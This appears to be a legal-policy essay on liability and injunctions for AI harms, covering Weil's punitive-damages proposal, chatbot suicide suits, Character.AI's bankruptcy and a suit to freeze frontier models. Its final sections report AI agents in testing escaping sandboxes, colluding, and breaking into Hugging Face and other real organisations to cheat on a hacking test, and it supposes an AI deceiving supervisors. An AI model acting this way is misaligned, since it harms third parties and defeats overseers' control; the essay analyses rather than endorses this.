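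Joseph Califano, then the secretary, declared phenformin an imminent hazard in July 1977. He considered how likely the drug was to cause severe harm before an ordinary hearing could finish, how losing it would affect patients, and whether a milder measure would be enough. He gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments, but a small group with no good alternative could still get the drug. Doctors who prescribed phenformin sued, and a federal court upheld the order in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977). It held that a hazard can be "imminent" without being a sudden crisis if people are likely to suffer serious harm before the ordinary procedure ends. That procedure ended in November 1978, more than a year after the suspension took effect.

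This trigger would suit AI better than one that required proof that a disaster would happen within hours, because it depends on what could happen before a normal hearing ended. Requiring a cabinet member's decision makes casual use less likely, but it leaves the power with a political appointee, who may act too slowly or for the wrong reasons. The 90-day transition would make sense for a flawed model that hospitals relied on, but not for one that was helping someone build a weapon.

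Califano also had years of medical reports about phenformin, and many patients could switch to insulin or another drug. An official deciding whether to suspend a new AI model might have only a few test results and no comparable record of injuries. The drug law is also easier to enforce. No company can sell a new drug without approval, so suspending the approval is enough to stop sales.

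## Gabriel Weil's proposal: punitive damages for catastrophes that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants AI developers to pay for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. If a system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, its developer would pay compensation for the actual harm and punitive damages for the risk of the disaster. Weil set out the idea in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and was still presenting it in February 2026, according to an event listing from Harvard College (2026).

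Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in events so large that nobody could collect compensation. An accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and use up any insurance. A worse one might leave no working courts, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. Because a developer can't pay more than it has (the judgment-proof problem), ordinary damages give it no more reason to prevent these outcomes than to prevent an accident just large enough to bankrupt it.

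Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, when smaller accidents reveal the same danger. Suppose a company has an AI system run a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants fall ill and suffer $100,000 of harm each. A more patient system might have behaved well until it had the chance to do something far worse, and the developer could not have been sure that this system would not do the same.

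In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil supposes that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

### What would have to change

Weil wants courts to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. Weil considers negligence law too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk. They do not ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a lighter car would have been enough. In negligence cases against AI developers, Weil expects courts to ask only whether the developers used standard safety methods. *Lance v. Wyeth* shows that courts sometimes ask whether a company should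 have sold a product at all, so negligence law may be less narrow than Weil suggests.

Punitive damages are the harder change, because American courts generally require malice or recklessness before awarding them, and a developer that tested its system carefully has shown neither. Weil would drop the requirement. He relies on an argument by Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky that punitive damages should make up for the times a wrongdoer escapes paying. If a company pays for only one in four of the injuries it causes because the other victims don't sue, it should pay four times the harm when it does pay. Weil extends this argument to catastrophes after which nobody could sue.

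Courts never adopted the Polinsky–Shavell rule, and in a 2024 AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil advised against expecting them to do so for AI. Many lawyers see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval, and disapproval makes little sense if the defendant did nothing wrong. Weil therefore looks mainly to legislatures, though he admits that when they change tort law, they almost always do so to limit liability.

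The third part of the framework, compulsory insurance, would also require legislation. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the amount of cover accordingly. The developer could deploy the system only if an insurer sold it a policy or investors put up the money. Like Trout's compulsory insurance, this would also restrain developers who do not believe in the danger.

A smaller change would let courts count the value of a victim's life to the victim when they set damages for a death. In almost every US state, the family can sue for its own losses and the estate for what the victim suffered before dying, but neither can claim this value. Taken literally, these rules would make the damages for a quick and painless human extinction zero. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, and Weil thinks courts could do the same.

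### How large the award must be

Punitive damages make a developer bear the full cost of a risk if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, equals the expected harm. Suppose a deployment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million people. At $10 million per death, the harm would be $100 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 million. Suppose the system also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a warning accident, which reveals the same danger but is small enough for the developer to compensate the victims. The punitive damages for that accident would need to be $1 billion. If the chance of a warning accident were 0.1 per cent, they would need to be $100 billion.

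Few companies could pay that. The last column below assumes the developer and its insurers can pay at most $20 billion, Trout's estimate of what commercial insurers could cover.

| Chance of a warning accident | Award needed | Developer's expected payment with a $20 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $20 million |
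| 0.01% | $1 trillion | $2 million |

Weil skips this step in his drug-trial example. A $2 billion award makes the developer bear $2 billion of expected harm only if the accident was certain to happen. If it had a 10 per cent chance of happening, the award should have been $20 billion, or $200 million per participant. Weil does allow for this in a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*.

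Different accidents would carry different penalties. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives this formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, and CP / CT is the plaintiff's share of the harm that courts can compensate. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable injuries.

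Suppose a system causes two accidents with $5 million of harm each, and the punitive damages total $1 billion. In one accident the system deceived its supervisors, and the elasticity is 1. In the other it miscalculated a dose, and the elasticity is 0.2. Because the harms are equal, the damages are divided in proportion to elasticity, so the victims of the deception share about $833 million and the victims of the wrong dose about $167 million. With an equal split, the developer might work on whichever accident was cheaper to prevent. With the weighting, deception carries five times the punitive damages, which pushes the developer towards precautions that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

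### The constitutional limits

A state legislature can abolish its own malice requirement, but punitive damages must also satisfy the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against one of its customers, which exposed him to a judgment larger than his policy limit. Utah's courts awarded him and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court overturned the punitive award by six votes to three, and wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process.

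The Court left room for higher ratios where an especially bad act causes little economic loss. Later that year, in *Mathias v. Accor*, a federal appeals court upheld a ratio of 37 to 1 against a motel that had knowingly rented out rooms with bedbugs. Weil's drug trial needs a ratio of 200 to 1, even before any adjustment for the chance of the accident, and the developer may have done nothing outrageous.

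*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is the more serious obstacle. An Oregon jury awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, after her lawyer urged jurors to think of all the other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. The jury may consider the danger to others only in judging how reprehensible the conduct was.

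Weil's plan depends on counting harm that never happened, and the Court had accepted in earlier cases that punitive damages can reflect potential harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the other side millions. But the Court explained in *Philip Morris* that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts this way. Nearly all of the $2 billion in the drug-trial case is for potential harm to other people. If the risk were spread evenly over 340 million Americans, each person's share would be about $6.

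Weil replies that a statute could warn companies about such awards in advance, which would meet the Court's concern about fair notice. A statute could also abolish the malice requirement, set a formula, and raise the compensation for a death, which would lower the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. But under current precedent, it could not let a private plaintiff collect punitive damages on behalf of everyone else.

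A legislature could avoid *Philip Morris* by creating a civil penalty for the risk, payable to the state, because a state can act for the whole public. The penalty would have to satisfy the Eighth Amendment, which bars fines that are grossly disproportionate to the offence. A court might not accept $2 billion as proportionate to an accident that did $10 million of harm, but it could consider the danger to everyone. Weil already proposes sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, so this would be a modest change to his proposal.

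### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Trout objects that courts would estimate these risks inconsistently and without much of the available information. Developers would then learn little from the awards about which dangers to reduce, and a company might benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on safety work.

Weil suggests that testers could examine each route to catastrophe separately. They would assess whether the system could take that route and, if so, how likely it was to do so. Adding up the results would give a minimum figure for the total risk. Jurors would have to set aside hindsight and decide what risk a reasonable developer would have estimated when it deployed the system.

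Weil points out that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of this kind, and that a jury at least has a specific failure to examine. Regulators must act earlier than a jury does, and must also decide what companies should do about the risk. Weil adds that individual juries can make mistakes as long as juries are right on average.

When awards are this large, a developer can expect to pay too little even if juries are right on average, because it cannot pay the highest awards in full. Suppose the correct award is $20 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $2 billion or $38 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer that can pay only $20 billion would pay either $2 billion or $20 billion, an average of $11 billion.

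Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, also argues that liability works even when experts disagree about the danger, because it charges companies for injuries that occur. That is true of compensation, but punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen make the disagreement matter again, as Weil accepted in the 2025 interview.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula. Damages would rise with the number of items an accident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil thinks the list is arbitrary and that many of its items are hard to answer with a yes or no, but he would accept a formula in a statute if someone found a good one.

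Trout's fee, which a developer would pay before each large training run, avoids much of this. In the example above, the fee would be $100 million no matter how likely a warning accident was, and most frontier developers could pay that. The limits on punitive damages would not apply to it. But someone would have to estimate the risk before the system had failed in any way.

### Hidden warnings and missing ones

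These awards give a developer a reason to prevent warning accidents, but it might do so without making a catastrophe less likely. The elasticity weighting helps as long as some accidents still happen, but if the developer prevents them all, there is no trial at which a court could award the damages.

If a $5 million filter cuts the chance of a warning accident from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the correct award rises from $1 billion to $100 billion. For a developer that can pay only $20 billion, however, the expected payment falls from $100 million to $20 million, a saving of $75 million after the cost of the filter. Weil acknowledges this danger, and the weighting does not remove it.

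Some catastrophes may give no warning, for example if a system hides its aims until it can succeed. Weil accepts that the scheme fails in such cases. By his figures, if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, the limit falls to ten times that loss.

Weil's paper assumes that insurers could cover $1 trillion, in which case it would take punitive damages from ten warning incidents to match the harm of a $10 trillion catastrophe. But Weil told the AXRP podcast that real policies cover only up to about $10 billion, and at that level it would take 1,000 incidents.

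For dangers that come without enough warnings, Weil would add a regulator that could ask a court to block a system, such as one with a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction. The proposal thus relies on regulation for some of the risks that motivated it. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists other cases that lawsuits would handle badly, including foreign developers with no assets in the victims' country and AI projects that a government has taken over. People also could not sue a company for publishing research that helped its rivals catch up and so led the leading companies to rush.

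### Insurers and the cost to useful work

The compulsory insurance would fail if nobody sold it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that AI is spreading much faster. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic and expect AI cover to grow as cyber cover did in the United States, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business. That growth is encouraging for ordinary AI losses, but the American cyber market is smaller than the $20 billion of cover that one developer might need under Weil's proposal.

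California, New York and some other states forbid insurers to pay punitive damages. Weil's statute would have to override those rules, or the compulsory insurance would exclude the largest part of the liability.

Weil argues that an insurer's refusal may be the right result, because if no insurer will cover a system at a price the developer can afford, the system's risks probably exceed its benefits. But an insurer may also refuse because it has no data, or because one very large claim could ruin it, and neither reason means the system is unsafe. The developer would then lose the right to release its product even though no official had found it dangerous.

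Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, makes a broader argument against strict liability. Many people already have insurance against injury, and making companies liable for every accident would duplicate much of that coverage. If the extra safety is worth less than the extra insurance costs, the people the rule is meant to protect end up worse off. Geistfeld is the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, so courts are likely to notice the argument. It is weaker for catastrophes, which people's own policies often exclude.

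Weil also argues that strict liability would not hold back useful AI, because it would stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That is right if the developer receives all the benefits. But suppose a model is worth $1 billion to society and carries $300 million of expected harm, but earns its developer only $200 million. Full liability would stop the model even though its benefits to society exceed its expected harm. Weil would address this with subsidies, which Congress already gives for some AI research. He also argues that regulation would hold back at least as much innovation for the same gain in safety.

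### Negligence, regulation or private governance

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil would make liability the main instrument. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, so officials cannot write rules that would ensure safety. A company that has met the rules has little reason to look for better precautions, but it will keep looking if it must pay for its accidents. This is also a good argument for strict liability over negligence, since under negligence a developer can stop looking for better precautions once it has followed established practice.

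For the same reason, Weil rejects a liability cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act, which leaves the public to bear the largest losses. Trout replies that insolvency caps liability anyway. Another proposal, published in Lawfare, would have frontier AI companies share residual liability, somewhat as nuclear reactor owners do.

Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, doubts that lawsuits can do this job at all. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional, he argues that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent extreme disasters, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such risks. Insurance premiums would be harder to ignore, but Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably will not work without liability.

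Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that tort law is wasteful because victims receive only about half of what defendants pay, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the 1986 vaccine programme. Ball also compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI developers should have similar protection when customers misuse their models.

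Under Ball's plan, the government would license several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that chose to join and met a demanding standard of care would be immune from tort suits over misuse by its customers. The certifiers would compete, so better methods could spread faster than a single agency could write rules.

Weil criticizes this approach mainly for taking rights away from people who never agreed to it, an objection he made about SB 813, a similar California bill. Bystanders, unlike customers, cannot avoid a developer whose certifier is lax. Certifiers that compete for developers' business may then lower their standards on the risks that fall on bystanders. Ball's plan has safeguards against this, but they depend on officials who can tell a good certifier from a bad one. Weil suggests that officials who could judge safety that well might as well enforce it directly.

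Ball and Weil disagree less about AI systems that act on their own. Ball accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and began defrauding people. Weil no longer wants strict liability for every misuse of a generally useful model. He has helped legislators in New York and Rhode Island draft bills that add liability only where the user neither intended nor could have foreseen what the system did. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also favour different rules for different kinds of AI harm.

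Weil has also suggested a compromise on private certification. Certified developers would be immune from suits by their own users but not from suits by bystanders, and developers that refused certification would be strictly liable.

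## Injury suits against OpenAI and Character.AI, and the suit to stop frontier development

Most of the injury suits against chatbot companies concern harm to one person, often a teenager who died by suicide. They are the first tests of doctrines that the victims of a catastrophe would need, such as whether an AI system is a product and whether its maker is liable for what a user does. A suit filed in November 2026 asks a court to stop frontier developers before a catastrophe happens.

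### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. He became deeply attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, their former employer.

Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) continue after the defendants asked her to dismiss it. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only which claims the law allows.

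Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Courts also generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. Conway held that the app is a product for claims that arise from its design, but not for claims that arise from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's design complaints included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

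This distinction would be easy to apply if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, because the damage would not have come from an idea. It would be harder to apply if a model told a terrorist how to make a pathogen, because the developer would blame the information and the victims would blame a missing safeguard. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would settle the wider question by treating AI systems as products.

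The defendants also argued that the First Amendment gives users a right to receive what the chatbot writes. According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, they could cite many decisions dismissing suits over speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI model.

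The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* The criticism has some merit, because readers may have a right to information whether or not a person wrote it. If higher courts agree with FIRE, claims about weak security or missing age checks could survive, but claims based on a model's answers to an attacker would be much harder to win.

No appeals court reviewed Conway's decision. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' suits without admitting liability. Conway then dismissed the case, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Other judges can follow her reasoning but do not have to. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that early wins like the one before Conway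 are giving plaintiffs "false hope".

### When the user performs the final act

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, for which nobody else is liable unless they had a special duty to prevent it, as a hospital does for a patient in its custody. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son.

Conway found a duty on another ground. Under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take care to reduce it. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the risk because Google employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. The defendants could also control the risk, since they decided how to release the app. The same reasoning would cover frontier developers, since they have publicly warned of risks.

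Plaintiffs must still connect the death to something the company did wrong. Garcia said that she would have kept her son off the app if the company had warned her of the dangers. The defendants objected that she had not claimed to read software warnings or monitor his use of technology. Conway did not require her to allege either, but proof that a parent ignored a warning could defeat such a claim at trial. A jury would also have heard that a therapist who did not know Setzer used the app had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder.

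The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI disputed causation, replying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Those messages help OpenAI show that it had safeguards, but the parents can also use them to argue that the system had detected the danger and should have ended the conversations.

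Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, and her estate says ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Her case is closer to a catastrophe because she was a bystander, as most victims of an AI-assisted attack would be, and because her son's final act against her was a crime.

### The state suits and the criminal investigation

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that these states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks.

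The eight states allege under consumer-protection law that OpenAI misled the public about safety. This makes causation less of an obstacle, because a state can usually obtain penalties for a deceptive claim without proving that the claim led to a particular death. Such cases can also be expensive for the defendant. Meta had already agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

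*8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. A judge who agreed would have to decide what counts as demonstrating alignment, and researchers have no accepted test for it.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. This reply addresses the claims about children better than the demand about self-improving models.

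Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had also announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. The accused gunman had consulted ChatGPT, and Uthmeier said prosecutors would charge a person with murder for giving the same answers. Florida punishes anyone who aids or counsels a crime as if they had committed it. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting. Uthmeier announced subpoenas for company records but no charges.

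A conviction on this theory would be difficult. Aiding a crime normally requires intending that it happen, and under respondeat superior an OpenAI employee would need to have had that intent. Manslaughter by culpable negligence, also a crime in Florida, would not require that intent, but prosecutors would have to show a gross disregard for human life that caused the deaths.

### What claimants can collect from Character.AI

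Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites court documents showing that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, that its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, and that by August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. These operating losses alone might have bankrupted it, so a developer can become judgment-proof without causing a catastrophe.

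A company's bankruptcy filing automatically pauses lawsuits against it. People with injury claims become creditors, and they are generally paid after secured lenders, bankruptcy costs, and certain wages and taxes. They share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. If $30 million remained to pay $150 million of claims, each creditor would get 20 cents on the dollar.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the buyer chosen for the platform, bid just over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the intellectual property, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the winning bid is cash. The two deals would bring in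 $44.7 million in cash. Character.AI owed more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

The bankruptcy court plans to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of old claims, so families may be unable to sue the app's new owner over past injuries.

Google is a better target for plaintiffs. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google, about fifty times the value of the two bankruptcy sales. Google also rehired the founders, and Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". A bankruptcy normally pauses suits only against the bankrupt company, and in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot free other defendants from liability without the claimants'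 consent.

In *Garcia*, Conway had allowed claims that Google supplied a component of the product and aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. She relied on allegations that Google contributed technology, provided specialised computing and knew of the danger. Victims of a small AI developer could try the same claims against its cloud provider or a large investor. To win an aiding claim, they would have to prove actual knowledge, and an ordinary cloud service open to any customer would probably not count as substantial help.

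Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, mainly over privacy. The proposed deal covered private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It placed no limits on how the buyer could use the conversations, as Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The attorneys general asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. They also argued that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards that state chatbot laws require.

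The company now says that no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to the buyer. That protects children's privacy but does not compensate anyone. Restrictions on data can also lower the sale price and leave less for creditors. The conversations are evidence in the injury suits, so somebody has to preserve them.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a California state court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). By the next day, no company had responded and no court had ruled (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

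The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. It lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction or the return of money, but not damages. To show that a practice is unlawful, they must identify another law that it breaks. Such a law is easier to identify for an AI agent's break-in than for training a more capable model.

Plaintiffs must also have standing, a personal stake in the dispute. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected a suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the plaintiffs thought might destroy the Earth. The court held that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury.

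California courts do not have to follow federal standing rules, but private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can count staff time as such a loss if the staff spent it responding to a practice that threatens the organisation's mission, and not on the lawsuit. The nonprofits could qualify this way, but they would find it harder to show that they have lost money because of models that nobody has built yet.

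Ripeness is a related obstacle. A court will decide only a dispute that is definite enough to judge, and the companies can argue that nobody can assess a model before it exists. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites harm that AI agents have allegedly caused already, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents make the dispute more concrete, but they would support an order for safer testing more readily than a ban on all new models, because an injunction should go no further than the violation requires.

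Before granting a preliminary injunction, a California judge weighs the plaintiffs' chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The threatened harm usually has to be probable, not just possible. Courts sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical waste site above an old mine, after experts predicted that the ground would sink and release the chemicals. One judge added that courts should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. That reasoning resembles the Hand formula and is the nonprofits' best argument, but it does not bind a California court.

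Much of the plaintiffs' evidence consists of the defendants' own statements, which a court can admit against them. The complaint cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. It also cites a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The filing carries more weight than an interview because Anthropic can be liable for misleading investors, though companies also list remote risks in such filings. A 2015 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI would probably end the world is weaker evidence about today's models.

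These warnings are better evidence that the companies foresaw the danger than that a catastrophe is likely soon or that stopping these companies would prevent one while developers elsewhere continued. If courts rely heavily on the warnings, executives will have a reason to stop giving them.

Even if a judge wanted to halt development at once with a preliminary injunction, California would require the private plaintiffs to provide security for the defendants' losses in case the order proved wrong. For five of the largest AI developers, that could be far more than four nonprofits could raise. State attorneys general usually do not have to provide security or show that they have lost money, so the eight states may have a better chance of getting a judge to consider limits on self-improving models.

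## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: crime and negligence when no person intended the act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The intrusion hurt no one, but a catastrophic attack could start the same way. Either would be hard to prosecute under computer-crime laws, which punish people who mean to break in.

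### What happened

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish, in more than 17,000 recorded actions. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible.

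Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own. The company had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had deliberately turned off some of the safeguards it puts on public models. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way to get it and went to Hugging Face for information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on the test.

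The research group METR investigated the intrusion with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, and the report quotes some that did so despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

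The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and their remit did not include staff decisions. The best public evidence of what people knew is therefore the timeline in OpenAI's technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
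- On 5 July, after an internal system crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the system offline and closed the holes it had found.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents got out again within days, and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, a new alert prompted an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day.

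In Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026), *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*, the law professor Peter Salib says that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI's account differs and is more detailed, but even by that account, OpenAI noticed nothing until six days after the break-in.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that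 15 real systems installed. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew that judgment. It now thinks the models showed "biased reasoning", by explaining away evidence that their targets were real, and "recklessness", by pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. One model recognised that its target was a real company but still attacked it.

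"Recklessness" here describes a model's behaviour. Criminal recklessness requires a person who knew of the risk, so the model's behaviour alone does not make its developer criminally reckless.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Four of its offences could fit an intrusion by AI agents.

| Provision | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the harm |
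|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2), obtaining information | intentional | none required |
| 1030(a)(5)(A), sending harmful code | no access required, but the sender must act knowingly | intent to cause damage |
| 1030(a)(5)(B), reckless damage | intentional | reckless |
| 1030(a)(5)(C), damage and loss | intentional | none required |

Lack of authorization is the easiest element to prove against OpenAI. The agents used other people's credentials and exploited security flaws to get into parts of Hugging Face's systems that were closed to outsiders. Some of the credentials were already exposed on the internet, but that did not give the agents permission to use them. A federal appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a company could not keep using Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had willingly shared their passwords (summarised in Jones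 Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

Access is harder, because a court must decide who did the accessing. The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, considered this for AI agents on 4 August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon for its users, and a trial judge had ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order, holding that the customer, not Perplexity, was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

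That ruling helps companies whose customers direct an agent, but it helps OpenAI less, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. The court also relied on the fact that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), whereas OpenAI's agents chose their own target. A court could treat OpenAI as the user, and therefore as the one that accessed Hugging Face, or it could decide that no person accessed it.

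Damage under the Act means harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying files may not qualify. But the agents also altered some of Hugging Face's systems, and the company had to rebuild the affected machines.

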